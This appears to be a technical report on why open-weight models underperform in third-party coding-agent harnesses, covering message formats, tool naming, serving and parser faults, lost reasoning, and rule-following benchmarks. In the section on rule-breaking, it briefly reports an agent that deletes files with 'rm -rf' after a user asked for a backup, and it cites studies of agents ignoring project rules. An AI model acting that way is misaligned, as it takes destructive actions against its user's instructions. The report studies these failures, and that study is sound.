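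The model's tendency to start with `print_tree`, whatever the prompt asked for, partly explains the low figure for `open_file`. Its use of `open_file` rose to 60% when the prompt gave both a file path and line numbers.

Where the tools were defined also mattered. The gpt-oss message format has two places for instructions, a system message and a developer message. Mavrin first defined the tools in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation says to put functions, and the model did not call them reliably. It called them reliably once Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message. Mavrin gives no call rates for the developer message, so the size of this effect is unknown.

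OpenAI's *Harmony response format* (2025), the format's specification, suggests a reason. It reserves the developer message for functions that a developer supplies, and the system message for built-in tools that the models used in training. It also advises developers to group their functions under the heading `functions`, so that the names do not clash with tools the model might have been trained on. If gpt-oss learned `print_tree` as a built-in tool, it learned to use the tool when its definition was in the system message. A third-party harness usually cannot put the definition there, because it sends its tools through an ordinary API and the server decides where they go.

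The gpt-oss models can also use tools they were not trained on. OpenAI trained them to call arbitrary functions defined in the developer message, and the larger model scored 67.8% at high reasoning effort on Tau-Bench Retail, a customer-service benchmark that supplies its functions this way. Training on specific tools may do the most harm when a new tool does the same job as one of them, such as editing a file.

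### What gets lost between Harmony and the usual API

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own message format, Harmony, and warns that the models "will not work correctly" without it. Every message has a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Every message the model writes also has a channel. Reasoning goes in the `analysis` channel, calls to a developer's functions go in `commentary`, and the answer for the user goes in `final`.

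In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a short note in `analysis` that it needs the weather function. It then starts a new message in `commentary`, with `functions.get_current_weather` as the recipient in the header and only `{"location":"San Francisco"}` in the body. The message ends with a special token, at which the server should stop generating so that the tool can run.

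Many harnesses reach gpt-oss through Chat Completions, a widely used API format that has no channels, so the server has to translate in both directions. OpenAI's guide *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) warns that a wrong translation can cause cascading errors and will at least make function calling worse.

The reasoning is especially easy to lose. gpt-oss calls tools partway through its reasoning, so it needs that reasoning back with each tool's result until it has given a final answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) says that Chat Completions has no official field for this and asks providers to use one called `reasoning`. Some providers use `reasoning_content` instead. If the harness and the server use different names, the model gets the tool's result without the reasoning that led to the call.

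The software running an agent can also treat a tool call as the final answer. A user on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, describes this in *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. The agent handled a few tool calls without trouble, but on questions that needed five or more, one call eventually came through as raw Harmony text, which ended the run. The chat template that OpenAI released with the weights may also have had faults. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a post on the model's Hugging Face page, lists differences between the template and the specification, mostly in tool calling.

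These reports describe what can go wrong but give no scores. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark in which a model rebuilds the contents of a file from the rest of its project, found that gpt-oss-20b made about 25 format errors per task in ordinary mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 75 steps. In one version, the prompt also described extra code-search tools, but the model never used them. The paper attributes these problems to Harmony and calls the model "fundamentally incompatible" with mini-SWE-agent.

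That goes too far, because Mavrin built a working harness for the same model by modifying mini-SWE-agent. *ReCUBE* set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token every time. OpenAI recommends a temperature of 1 for gpt-oss. At 0, a model that has written one malformed reply may be more likely to repeat it, so some of the 25 errors could come from this setting.

### The reproduced scores

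Mavrin's harness reads and writes Harmony directly, without converting it to Chat Completions. It defines the discovered tools in the system message and lets the model retry a malformed call up to ten times. Mavrin ran gpt-oss-20b in this harness on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Test | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
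| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

The coding scores are within 0.3 points of each other. Such a small difference is partly luck, because each score has an interval of about four points on either side and the sets of tasks differ slightly. Still, a large remaining gap is very unlikely.

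The medium-effort result is the cleaner of the two because at high effort the model's long reasoning often overflowed the context window, and Mavrin restarted those attempts until the model reached a final answer. The restarts did not depend on whether the answer was correct, but they gave the model another chance at tasks that ordinary mini-SWE-agent would have ended as failures. Mavrin does not say how many restarts there were, and OpenAI does not explain in its model card how its own harness handled overflows.

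The experiment shows that gpt-oss-20b can reach its published score in a harness that anyone can download, so OpenAI's figure did not depend on a secret advantage. It is less clear why the leaderboard score is so low, because Mavrin changed the tools, message format and error handling together, and nobody knows how much each contributed. Four runs would separate the effects of the tools and the message format by testing bash alone and the trained tools, each through Chat Completions and through Harmony.

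Mavrin also has no baseline score for gpt-oss-20b. The leaderboard's 26% is for gpt-oss-120b, and Mavrin assumes that the smaller model would do no better. This is plausible but not certain, since OpenAI's own medium-effort scores put the smaller model slightly ahead, at 53.2% against 52.6%. Mavrin did not run the larger model in the new harness either. Mavrin calls that model's 36-point gap "the expected cost of harness mismatch", which is too confident because around 10 of those points may be due to reasoning effort. Still, a modest error in the baseline would not explain the difference between 26% and 53.3%, and the harness is by far the most likely cause.

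### Whether Devstral shows the same thing

Mavrin argues that any model trained on particular tools and a particular format might underperform in a generic harness, and gives Devstral Small 2 as a second example. This open-weight coding model from Mistral, with 24 billion parameters, scores 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified in Mistral's own harness and 56.4% on the public leaderboard, a gap of 11.6 points.

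Closed models also show a gap of this size. In results collected by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 63.7% in Anthropic's harness and 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 72.7% and 64.9%. Model makers have an incentive to publish their best result, and a bare harness provides less help, so a loss of around 10 points may be normal when a model is run in mini-SWE-agent instead of its maker's harness.

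The Claude models also recover almost all of the loss in SWE-agent, another third-party harness, which adds editing tools to the shell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 63.2% there and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 72.4%, both within half a point of Anthropic's own figures. They seem to have done worse in mini-SWE-agent because it lacks good tools, not because a third party built it. Devstral's gap could have the same cause, and nobody has done for Devstral what Mavrin did for gpt-oss, so the gap is weak support for the idea that unfamiliar formats are to blame.

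### Renaming the tools

A more controlled test is to change the tools' names while keeping the model and task the same. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, did this in 16 environments, including text games, databases and a simulated shop. They replaced each action's name first with a synonym and then with a meaningless label. The prompt still included a description of what each action did, so the model had the information it needed to use the renamed actions.

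AgentLM-14b, an older model fine-tuned on recorded agent work in the original environments, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 in the shop when synonyms replaced the original names, and to 3.1 with meaningless labels. GPT-3.5 rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with meaningless labels. Gu and colleagues measured the effect of training more directly by testing a newer model, Qwen3-14B, before and after fine-tuning. In a household text game, fine-tuning raised its score from 50.5% to 55% with the original names, but lowered it from 49% to 44% with synonyms and from 45% to 36% with meaningless labels.

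Renaming actions therefore does the most harm to models trained on the original names, but there are exceptions in both directions. AgentLM-14b lost nothing when the database actions were renamed. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues had not fine-tuned, scored the same on the shopping task when synonyms replaced the action names, but its score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when meaningless labels did.

The size of a change is also a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. *AgentPerturb* (2026) includes 67 small alterations to the tools given to one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered the success rate by only about five points. Replacing a tool's description was a smaller edit but lowered it the most. A model may still succeed without a tool if another can do the same work, but a poor description leaves it with little information about how to use an unfamiliar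 tool.

### Changing how the model edits files

The case of gpt-oss depended largely on one editing tool, and several people have compared editing tools on the same model. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Bölük (2026) tested 16 models on 180 small repairs to files from React, a JavaScript library. Each model tried three tools. The first was the Codex patch format, which gpt-oss calls without being asked. The second, replacement, requires the model to copy the old text exactly and supply the new text. The third, which Bölük invented, labels every line with a short code so that the model can refer to a line without copying it.

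The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Patches failed 46.2% of the time for GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, and 50.7% of the time for Grok 4, a closed one. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with line codes. So the tool that gpt-oss performs badly without is close to unusable for some other capable models. This is strong evidence that the fit between a tool and a model matters more than the quality of the tool. Closed models also failed as badly as GLM-4.7, which suggests that being open-weight is not in itself the problem.

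The effect is larger on Bölük's tasks than it would be in ordinary work. The prompt describes the bug and names the function it is in, so the model mostly has to make the edit. On a real GitHub issue, the model also has to find the bug and work out a fix, and it usually has other ways to change a file if one tool keeps failing.

*Hashline vs Replace*, a small retest by nwyin, found no clear winner between line codes and replacement across three models and 60 tasks in Python, TypeScript and Rust. Qwen3.5-397B, the only open-weight model, solved 52 tasks with each tool. Gemini 3 Flash solved 54 with replacement and 49 with line codes. Most of the failed replacements that nwyin examined contained invented text or line numbers copied in by mistake, and hardly any failed over spacing alone. The retest casts doubt on the benefit of line codes, but it left out the patch format, so it doesn't address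 the harm that patches do to models unused to them.

Other comparisons that leave out OpenAI's patch format also find small effects. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) found that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, performed about equally well whether they replaced passages or rewrote the whole file. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when it lost a specialised editing tool and had to use plain replacement, although its cost rose by 38.7%. Replacement and whole-file rewriting require little more than ordinary code, while a patch has to follow a notation that a model may never have been trained on.

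Harness developers already act on these differences. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, found eight approaches to editing files. Aider picks an editing format for each model, and OpenHands includes three sets of editing tools, one of them OpenAI's patch format and another adapted from Gemini's. Even a native harness can diverge from what its model learned. Between April and July, Mistral's own harness, Mistral Vibe, replaced an editing format that tolerated small mismatches with one that requires an exact match.

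## How serving software and API translation break tool calls

Part of gpt-oss's trouble came from Harmony, a message format that servers have to translate for most harnesses. Translation can go wrong for other models too, and many failures that look like the model's may come from the serving software between the model and the harness. Closed models usually run on their makers' own servers, where one team controls the chat template, the parser and the checks on the output. An open-weight model runs on many hosts with different software and settings, and any host can corrupt a tool call that the model wrote correctly.

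### The same weights on different hosts

Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, built a test of hosts after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. It reports schema accuracy, the share of tool-calling replies that satisfy the schema, and a score for whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot does:

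F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the host's tool-calling replies for which Moonshot's API also called a tool. R is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling replies for which the host also called one. Replies vary by chance, so Moonshot's API averages 84% when tested against itself, and the company accepts any host above 80%.

These are some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 2025.

| Host or serving software | Replies with a tool call | Schema accuracy |
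|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% |

Only Nebius, at 50.6%, and Groq, at 69.5%, fell below the F1 threshold. Nebius called tools about half as often as Moonshot did. The other hosts called tools at roughly the right times, but several got a quarter or more of the calls wrong.

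Some of those invalid calls come from the model rather than the host. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a contributor's attempt to match Moonshot's results with vLLM. By the end, vLLM had an F1 of 83.6%, about as close to Moonshot's API as two runs of that API are to each other. But 318 calls still failed validation, and the contributor found that the model sometimes called tools missing from the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's servers prevent this with the Enforcer, a form of constrained decoding that stops the model from naming a tool it doesn't have, but vLLM had no equivalent.

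So Moonshot's 100% is a score for the weights and the Enforcer together, and it hides mistakes that the weights make. Six of the hosts and serving programs in the full results scored between 72% and 76%, which suggests a shared cause, plausibly the lack of an Enforcer.

The differences between hosts continued into 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published alongside Kimi K2.6, calls them "widespread" and traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces the right settings in thinking mode, and the company gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their software. Moonshot sells access to its own API, so it has an interest in casting doubt on other hosts.

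Salikhov, who has no such interest, found similar problems in *Open models as a `gpt-5.4-mini` replacement in the Exoskeleton agent* (2026). Salikhov ran one unchanged agent on 100 tasks in a simulated online shop, using ten families of open models through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several hosts. Gemma 4 would not start on two of the three hosts Salikhov tried, and on the third it scored zero on 24 tasks because of badly encoded tool calls. Host errors caused one Qwen 3.6 model to fail 10–14% of its tasks in every run. Kimi K2.7 worked reliably only on Moonshot's servers, and only after Salikhov stopped forcing it to call a tool in every reply. With that requirement in place, some requests failed with the error `tool_choice 'required' is incompatible with thinking enabled`.

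### Before the request reaches the model

A chat template can leave the model's tools out of the prompt. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a study of tool calling in vLLM, found that the template for DeepSeek-Coder, an older model, always does this. The harness sends the tool schemas, so its log looks normal, but the model replies as if it had no tools. For Mistral models, even the official template that vLLM recommends for parallel tool calls raised the error rate from 2% to 42%.

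A small template fault disrupted tool calls in Kimi K2's first run on vLLM. Moonshot's API produced 1,286 valid calls on the test, while vLLM produced 218. The prompt should have ended with special tokens that open the assistant's turn, but vLLM dropped the option that adds them without raising an error. Kimi's template code accepted that option only through a catch-all for extra arguments, and for security reasons vLLM passes only arguments that the code declares by name. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often continued with plain text instead of starting a reply. In the log, requests that should have led to a tool call ended with `finish_reason: stop`.

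The contributor found the cause by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the resulting text to a lower-level endpoint, which eliminated most of the failures.

Another fault appeared only when the conversation contained a tool call with no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and Kimi's template, which expected a string, printed `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` into the prompt. A short test with one user message would miss this fault, but a coding agent would trigger it as soon as the model called a tool without writing any text.

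A server's context limit can also remove or block the tool schemas. Operators often set this limit well below what the model supports, to save memory. For example, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran vLLM with a limit of 4,096 tokens for one of its checks. Claude Code's preamble alone is four times that size.

Some servers reject a request that is too long, which produces a clear error. In one of Salikhov's runs, the agent sent a 289,000-token request to a Qwen model with a 262,000-token limit, and the host returned a 400 error. The problem would be harder to diagnose if the server silently dropped the oldest tokens. Tool schemas usually come near the start of the prompt, so they could be among the first tokens dropped, and the model would then write prose or guess at tool names. This is inferred from the order of the prompt, not from a logged case. The log of such a failure might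 resemble the Continue user's gpt-oss session, in which the model called `repo_browser` tools.

### After the model writes a call

Once the model has written a call, the parser has to recognise it. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) notes that servers differ in whether they parse calls at all. Ollama, a program for running models locally, accepts tools only for models it lists as supporting them. vLLM and another serving program, SGLang, recognise calls only if the operator names a parser.

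With the wrong parser, the call stays in the reply as ordinary text. kuroko, in *What Happens When Local LLMs Fail at Tool Calling*, gave seven local models the task of adding a function to a five-line Python file. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B printed this inside a code block and did nothing else:

`{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "hello.py"}}`

The tool name and argument were both correct, but the structured field for tool calls was empty, so the harness had nothing to run. *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system for running physics simulations, had the same problem with the Qwen2.5-Coder family and added code that searches the reply for JSON and repairs it if it is cut short.

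kuroko treats this as confusion on the model's part. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* gives reason to blame the software instead. With the parser that vLLM's documentation lists for Qwen2.5 models, the server recognised none of Qwen2.5-Coder's calls at any model size. With a community-made parser and a matching template, it recognised 196 of 200. The new template also changed what the model read, so the repair may have improved the calls as well as recovering them. Either way, a score of zero says almost nothing about whether the model can choose a tool. SWE-Lego's unparseable calls in OpenCode may be a similar case.

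A parser written for one version of a model can also fail on another. *IntentKV* (2026) reports that output from GLM-4-9B was garbled because SGLang's parser was written for the later GLM-4.5, which uses a different template. vLLM's parser for Kimi K2 was correct but too strict. It required each call to have an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and when the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded an otherwise valid call. The model was often copying identifiers that another system had left in the conversation history. Moonshot's own API rewrites those identifiers before passing them to the model.

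Streaming, in which the server sends a reply piece by piece, can also break tool calls. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models from the company Poolside, found that open-source parsers could produce invalid calls when one piece contained more than one token. The same reply could therefore parse correctly or fail depending on how the server divided it.

Sometimes a tool call is missing because the model never generated it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* tested models while the server also forced their answers into a fixed structure. The models made no tool calls in more than 200 queries. A search of the raw text found none either, so the parser had not lost any. The constraint on the answer presumably blocked the tokens that begin a call. Constrained decoding can thus prevent invalid calls, as Moonshot's Enforcer does, or prevent all calls, depending on what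 it constrains.

A compatibility layer, which converts one vendor's API into another's, can also damage a call. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of serving faults, records a case in LiteLLM, a proxy that many developers use to reach different models. When a model made several calls at once, Ollama numbered them correctly, but LiteLLM reset the number to zero for every piece of the stream. The harness therefore treated separate calls as one and joined their arguments. If a model asked to read two files, for example, the harness might end up with `{"path":"a.py"}{"path":"b.py"}`, which is not valid JSON, and the log would show a malformed call that the model never wrote.

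Tool calls can also fail because two software layers expect different formats for a detail that doesn't involve the model. *IntentKV* found that SGLang gave each tool call an identifier made of `call_` followed by 24 characters, while Mistral's validation code accepts only nine-character identifiers made of letters and digits. The model's first call went through, but when the harness sent back the result with the long identifier, the server returned a 500 error, so every session broke on its second turn.

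### Reasoning lost between calls

Models other than gpt-oss may also need their earlier reasoning sent back with each tool result. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?*, on the open-weight model MiniMax-M2, says that much of the feedback about performance gaps came from users who had accidentally discarded this reasoning. The company blames both the Chat Completions API, which doesn't support passing reasoning back, and applications that leave the reasoning out even when their API supports it.

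MiniMax (2025) compared M2 with and without its earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², a customer-service benchmark, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, which tests web research. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4, a difference of 11 tasks out of 500. MiniMax does not say how many times it ran each version, so the coding gain could be chance. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) again reports "consistent gains" from keeping the reasoning but gives no figures.

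A harness can lose the model's reasoning by sending tool results as user messages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the model keeps its reasoning while tool results arrive and discards it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, send tool results as user messages, so the model's template treats each result as a new user request and removes the reasoning that led to the call.

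DeepSeek changed the rule in its next generation of models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model now keeps all its reasoning in conversations that use tools, even after a new user message. But if a harness sends tool results as user messages, the software may not detect that the conversation uses tools. DeepSeek still recommends turning thinking off in such harnesses. It gives no scores, so the effect of this mismatch on performance is unknown.

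Lost reasoning often leaves no error in the log, although the model may work out the same plan again. DeepSeek's API now makes the loss visible by rejecting some requests that omit earlier reasoning. In *Compatibility with DeepSeek model's design to return reasoning content after tool calls?*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, users report that requests to DeepSeek V4 fail because `reasoning_content` "must be passed back to the API". One user wrote a small proxy that adds the missing field.

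There is also evidence that losing old reasoning can be harmless. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, deleted all of DeepSeek V4 Flash's past reasoning after each step on 80 tasks. The average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and on the 20 coding tasks it barely changed, from 69.1 to 69.2. The rise in the average is probably partly luck, because deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised it by 5.3 points. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that an agent always needs its full reasoning history.

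In smaller tests, Wang and colleagues found that the effect of deleting reasoning depended on whether the information in it existed elsewhere. Keeping only the latest reasoning preserved the full score of 0.872, while deleting all reasoning lowered it to 0.675. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, clearing the reasoning that followed made no difference. This may explain why MiniMax saw so little effect on SWE-bench Verified. A coding agent's edits and test results preserve much of its thinking, whereas an agent handling a customer's request may have its plan only in its reasoning.

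### How small faults add up

Even rare faults matter in a long session. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a run of n calls contains no failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of calls fail, about 36% of 50-call runs contain no failure, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If 0.5% fail, about 78% of runs contain none. A host with 99.5% schema accuracy would therefore have more than twice as many failure-free runs as a host with 98%, even though the two accuracies look almost equally good in a table.

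The same formula gives unrealistic results for the worst hosts if we assume that one bad call ruins a run. At vLLM's 76% accuracy in Moonshot's test, only about one 50-call run in a million would have no bad calls, so a coding agent would almost never finish a long task. Retries let an agent recover from many bad calls. If the first attempt and the retry each fail 2% of the time, independently, both fail only 0.04% of the time, and 98% of 50-call runs never have two failures in a row on the same step.

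Retries help much less when the cause of the failure hasn't changed. Mistral's validator will reject the same long identifier every time. In kuroko's test, the system prompt told Qwen3-14B to retry after an error, and the model repeated a failing `cat hello.py` command until it reached the ten-step limit, using about 30,000 tokens. After kuroko added a line forbidding it to repeat a failed call, the model finished the task in three calls and about 9,000 tokens, though that was a single run.

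A harness also can't retry a failure it doesn't detect. A tool call left as plain text usually ends the session, so one such fault can make the whole task fail. On the other hand, if failures cluster in a few sessions, more sessions will have no failures than the formula predicts. A 2% failure rate could mean that every call fails in one session out of fifty and none fail in the rest.

### Whether the faults say anything about harnesses

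All of these faults are bugs or wrong settings that people can fix. On this view, they explain some bad scores but offer no lasting lessons about how to design a harness. The repairs can be quick. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* reports 2026 tests of the company's serving software, Dynamo. With Kimi K2.6, version 1.2.0 failed 22 of 36 tests, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of the failures to Dynamo. The development version that followed failed only two, neither because of Dynamo.

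But new models keep introducing new formats. DeepSeek-V4 introduced a tool-call format that reduces errors with special characters, and every server needed a parser for it. Old faults can also last for years. In September 2026, vLLM's documentation still listed the parser that recognises none of Qwen2.5-Coder's calls, although someone had already reported the mismatch.

When two harnesses use the same server, a server fault can explain why a model does well in one and badly in the other only if the harnesses use the server differently. For example, mini-SWE-agent can bypass the tool-call parser, while Claude Code depends on it and needs a larger context limit. A harness's design therefore influences how many of these faults affect a model, even if the harness causes none of them.

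Reliable serving doesn't make the models perform equally well either. Salikhov found hosts that ran MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Super, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick without trouble, but the models still averaged between 55% and 83% on the shop tasks. The two GPT-5.4 models Salikhov had built the agent for averaged 91%.

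## The case that some models cannot meet a harness's demands

The models themselves may account for the gap that remained in Salikhov's shop test even with reliable hosts. People who build a harness around a strong model can assume it will follow long instructions, choose sensibly among many tools and detect when a call isn't helping. A weaker model may not do these things reliably. If so, weaker models should break more of a harness's rules and waste more calls, and they should do better in a simpler harness.

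### Breaking a rule and failing a task

Pass rates don't reflect most rule-breaking, because the tests check only the finished code. MiniMax (2026) cites complaints from its users, including one about an agent that deletes files with `rm -rf` after the user has asked for a backup before any change.

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes OctoCodingBench, MiniMax's benchmark for this problem. The benchmark has 217 coding tasks, each with about 33 yes-or-no checks. The checks test whether a model follows rules from the system prompt, the tool schemas, the user's messages and files such as `CLAUDE.md`, in which a project keeps instructions for agents. Three language models read each trajectory and judge every check.

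Claude Opus 4.5 followed 85.6% of the rules, but it followed every rule in only 28.1% of the tasks. The best open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.1, followed 83.9% of the rules, and it followed every rule in 18.2% of the tasks. Two closed models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on the second measure, each following every rule in just under 15% of the tasks.

The fall from 85.6% to 28.1% is less steep than it would be if models broke each rule independently. A model that followed each of 33 rules with a probability of 0.856 would then follow all of them only 0.6% of the time (0.856³³ ≈ 0.006). The broken rules must therefore cluster in particular tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against commits that agents had made in public repositories. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never. An instruction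 that agents never follow probably conflicts with a habit or goes unread, and a shorter list of rules wouldn't fix either problem.

The scores also depend on who does the scoring. MiniMax's launch announcement reports 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.1% for MiniMax-M2.1, both about eight points higher than in the paper. MiniMax also helped build a benchmark on which its own model does well.

Ding and colleagues also compared three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 4.4% in Kilo, a larger relative drop than any open-weight model had between those two harnesses. But the overall averages match the per-harness scores only if about four in five tasks ran in Claude Code, so the scores for the other two harnesses are based on few tasks.

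### Longer sessions

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in Claude Code on 100 software projects. Each project takes about seven turns, during which the user adds or changes rules. After every turn, the researchers scored how well the model followed the rules, and they separately checked whether the finished program worked. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent.

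| Model | Rules followed | Turns with every rule followed | Functions that work | Projects with every function working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 78.6 | 8.7 | 90.2 | 37 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 76.5 | 8.9 | 83.0 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 74.7 | 6.4 | 79.2 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 73.2 | 7.8 | 75.2 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 71.0 | 11.1 | 66.5 | 14 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (closed) | 68.8 | 2.0 | 66.5 | 9 |

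Models that follow more rules also tend to write working programs, but the two scores measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6 got 90.2% of the functions working and still broke at least one rule in more than nine out of ten turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most perfect turns of any model in the table, yet its programs were among the worst.

Whether a model is open-weight does not explain the differences in scores here. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, followed the most rules of all 11 models, at 80.4%. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B (60.6%) and the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 (64.7%) had the two lowest scores. GLM-5.2's lead warrants some caution because its maker, Zhipu AI, co-wrote the benchmark and supplied some of the original tasks. GLM-5.2 did worse in OpenCode, where it followed 76.8% of the rules and its share of perfect turns fell from 12.7% to 6.7%.

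The gap between models widens as a session goes on. In the first two turns, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 82.4% of the rules and Qwen3.5-27B followed 68.3%. By turns nine and ten, the figures were 76.2% and 50.5%. This is good evidence that some models cannot follow rules reliably through a long session, though only the longer projects reach those turns. Nearly all the models handled file encodings and locations well, but they had far more trouble with exact quantities and with doing work in a set order.

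### Obedience and habit

An agent can satisfy a rule without attending to it if the rule matches what the agent would have done anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) reran tasks with rules left out to see what models do by default. They then scored 12 models separately on the rules that oppose those defaults.

All 12 models did worse on rules that oppose their defaults, by 5.8 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 85.9% to 78.6%, while the open-weight GLM-5.1 fell from 78.8% to 75.2%, so Claude's lead shrank from 7.1 points to 3.4. About half of Claude's apparent advantage in following rules may therefore come from defaults that already match them. The exact gap is uncertain because a language model judged compliance with most of the rules, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62.1% of a sample.

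Huang and colleagues also gave nine older models pairs of conflicting rules in different places. The models usually followed rules in the system prompt, project files and the user's message over rules in tool descriptions. They were least likely to follow rules in the descriptions of skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can load. So if a harness explains how to use a tool only in that tool's description, a model is likely to follow a conflicting rule in the system prompt or the user's message instead.

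### Unable or merely unprompted

A model may break a rule it is able to follow because it hasn't read the rule. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave agents real issues from projects that have rules for AI contributors, such as running certain checks before submitting. When the harness didn't automatically load the file with the relevant rule, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs.

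Two of the models ran in Codex, their maker's own harness. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of its runs, but GPT-5.3-Codex in only 4%. The harness was the same, so the difference must come from the models. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex was able to comply, since it ran the checks in all 27 cases after one message naming the rule it had broken. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only open-weight model in the study, ran the checks in 14 of 26 runs in OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran them in 11 of 26 in Claude Code.

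Ding and colleagues got a similar result by telling models which checks they had failed and letting them try again. The share of tasks in which the model passed every check rose from 21.4% to 38.2% for GLM-4.6 and from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of that gain could come from the second attempt alone, since no model got a second attempt without feedback. Still, the weaker model gained more, which suggests that a harness can partly make up for a model's poor adherence by checking the model's work.

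Even the best models often fail to meet other demands. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) gives agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and 82 tools for office work. The best configuration passes 36.2% of trials, and most leading systems pass fewer than 25%.

### One query, 254 times

*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes how the company Funnel compared two models in its own harness, an internal data agent rather than a coding agent. The system randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8, a closed one.

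GLM-5.2 made 19 tool calls per task on average, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM's tasks still took 14% longer overall. In two runs, GLM executed the same successful SQL query 113 and 254 times without getting any closer to an answer. In one of them, it repeated the query to get more data from a tool that shows only a 20-row preview.

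Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than most, but the post doesn't give the number of tasks. If GLM-5.2 handled only about 43 tasks, those two runs would account for the whole difference in the averages. The post also doesn't give success rates, so the extra calls may have added time without making the answers worse.

armincat thinks it would be a mistake to blame only the model. Some of Funnel's saved instructions referred to database tables that did not exist. Some tool descriptions were ambiguous, and nothing in the harness stopped repeated calls. Claude Opus 4.8 worked around most of these faults. According to a postscript, GLM-5.2 later did well at Funnel too, presumably after the company had fixed them. The experiment therefore shows a real difference between the models, but one that appeared when the harness was faulty.

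Other developers have seen open-weight models get stuck in the same way. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, runs on an open model that repeats tool calls instead of finishing. A reminder from the harness stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. In an example from *CARE-PO* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters reached the limit on calls without answering. Only 5 of its 20 calls moved the task forward.

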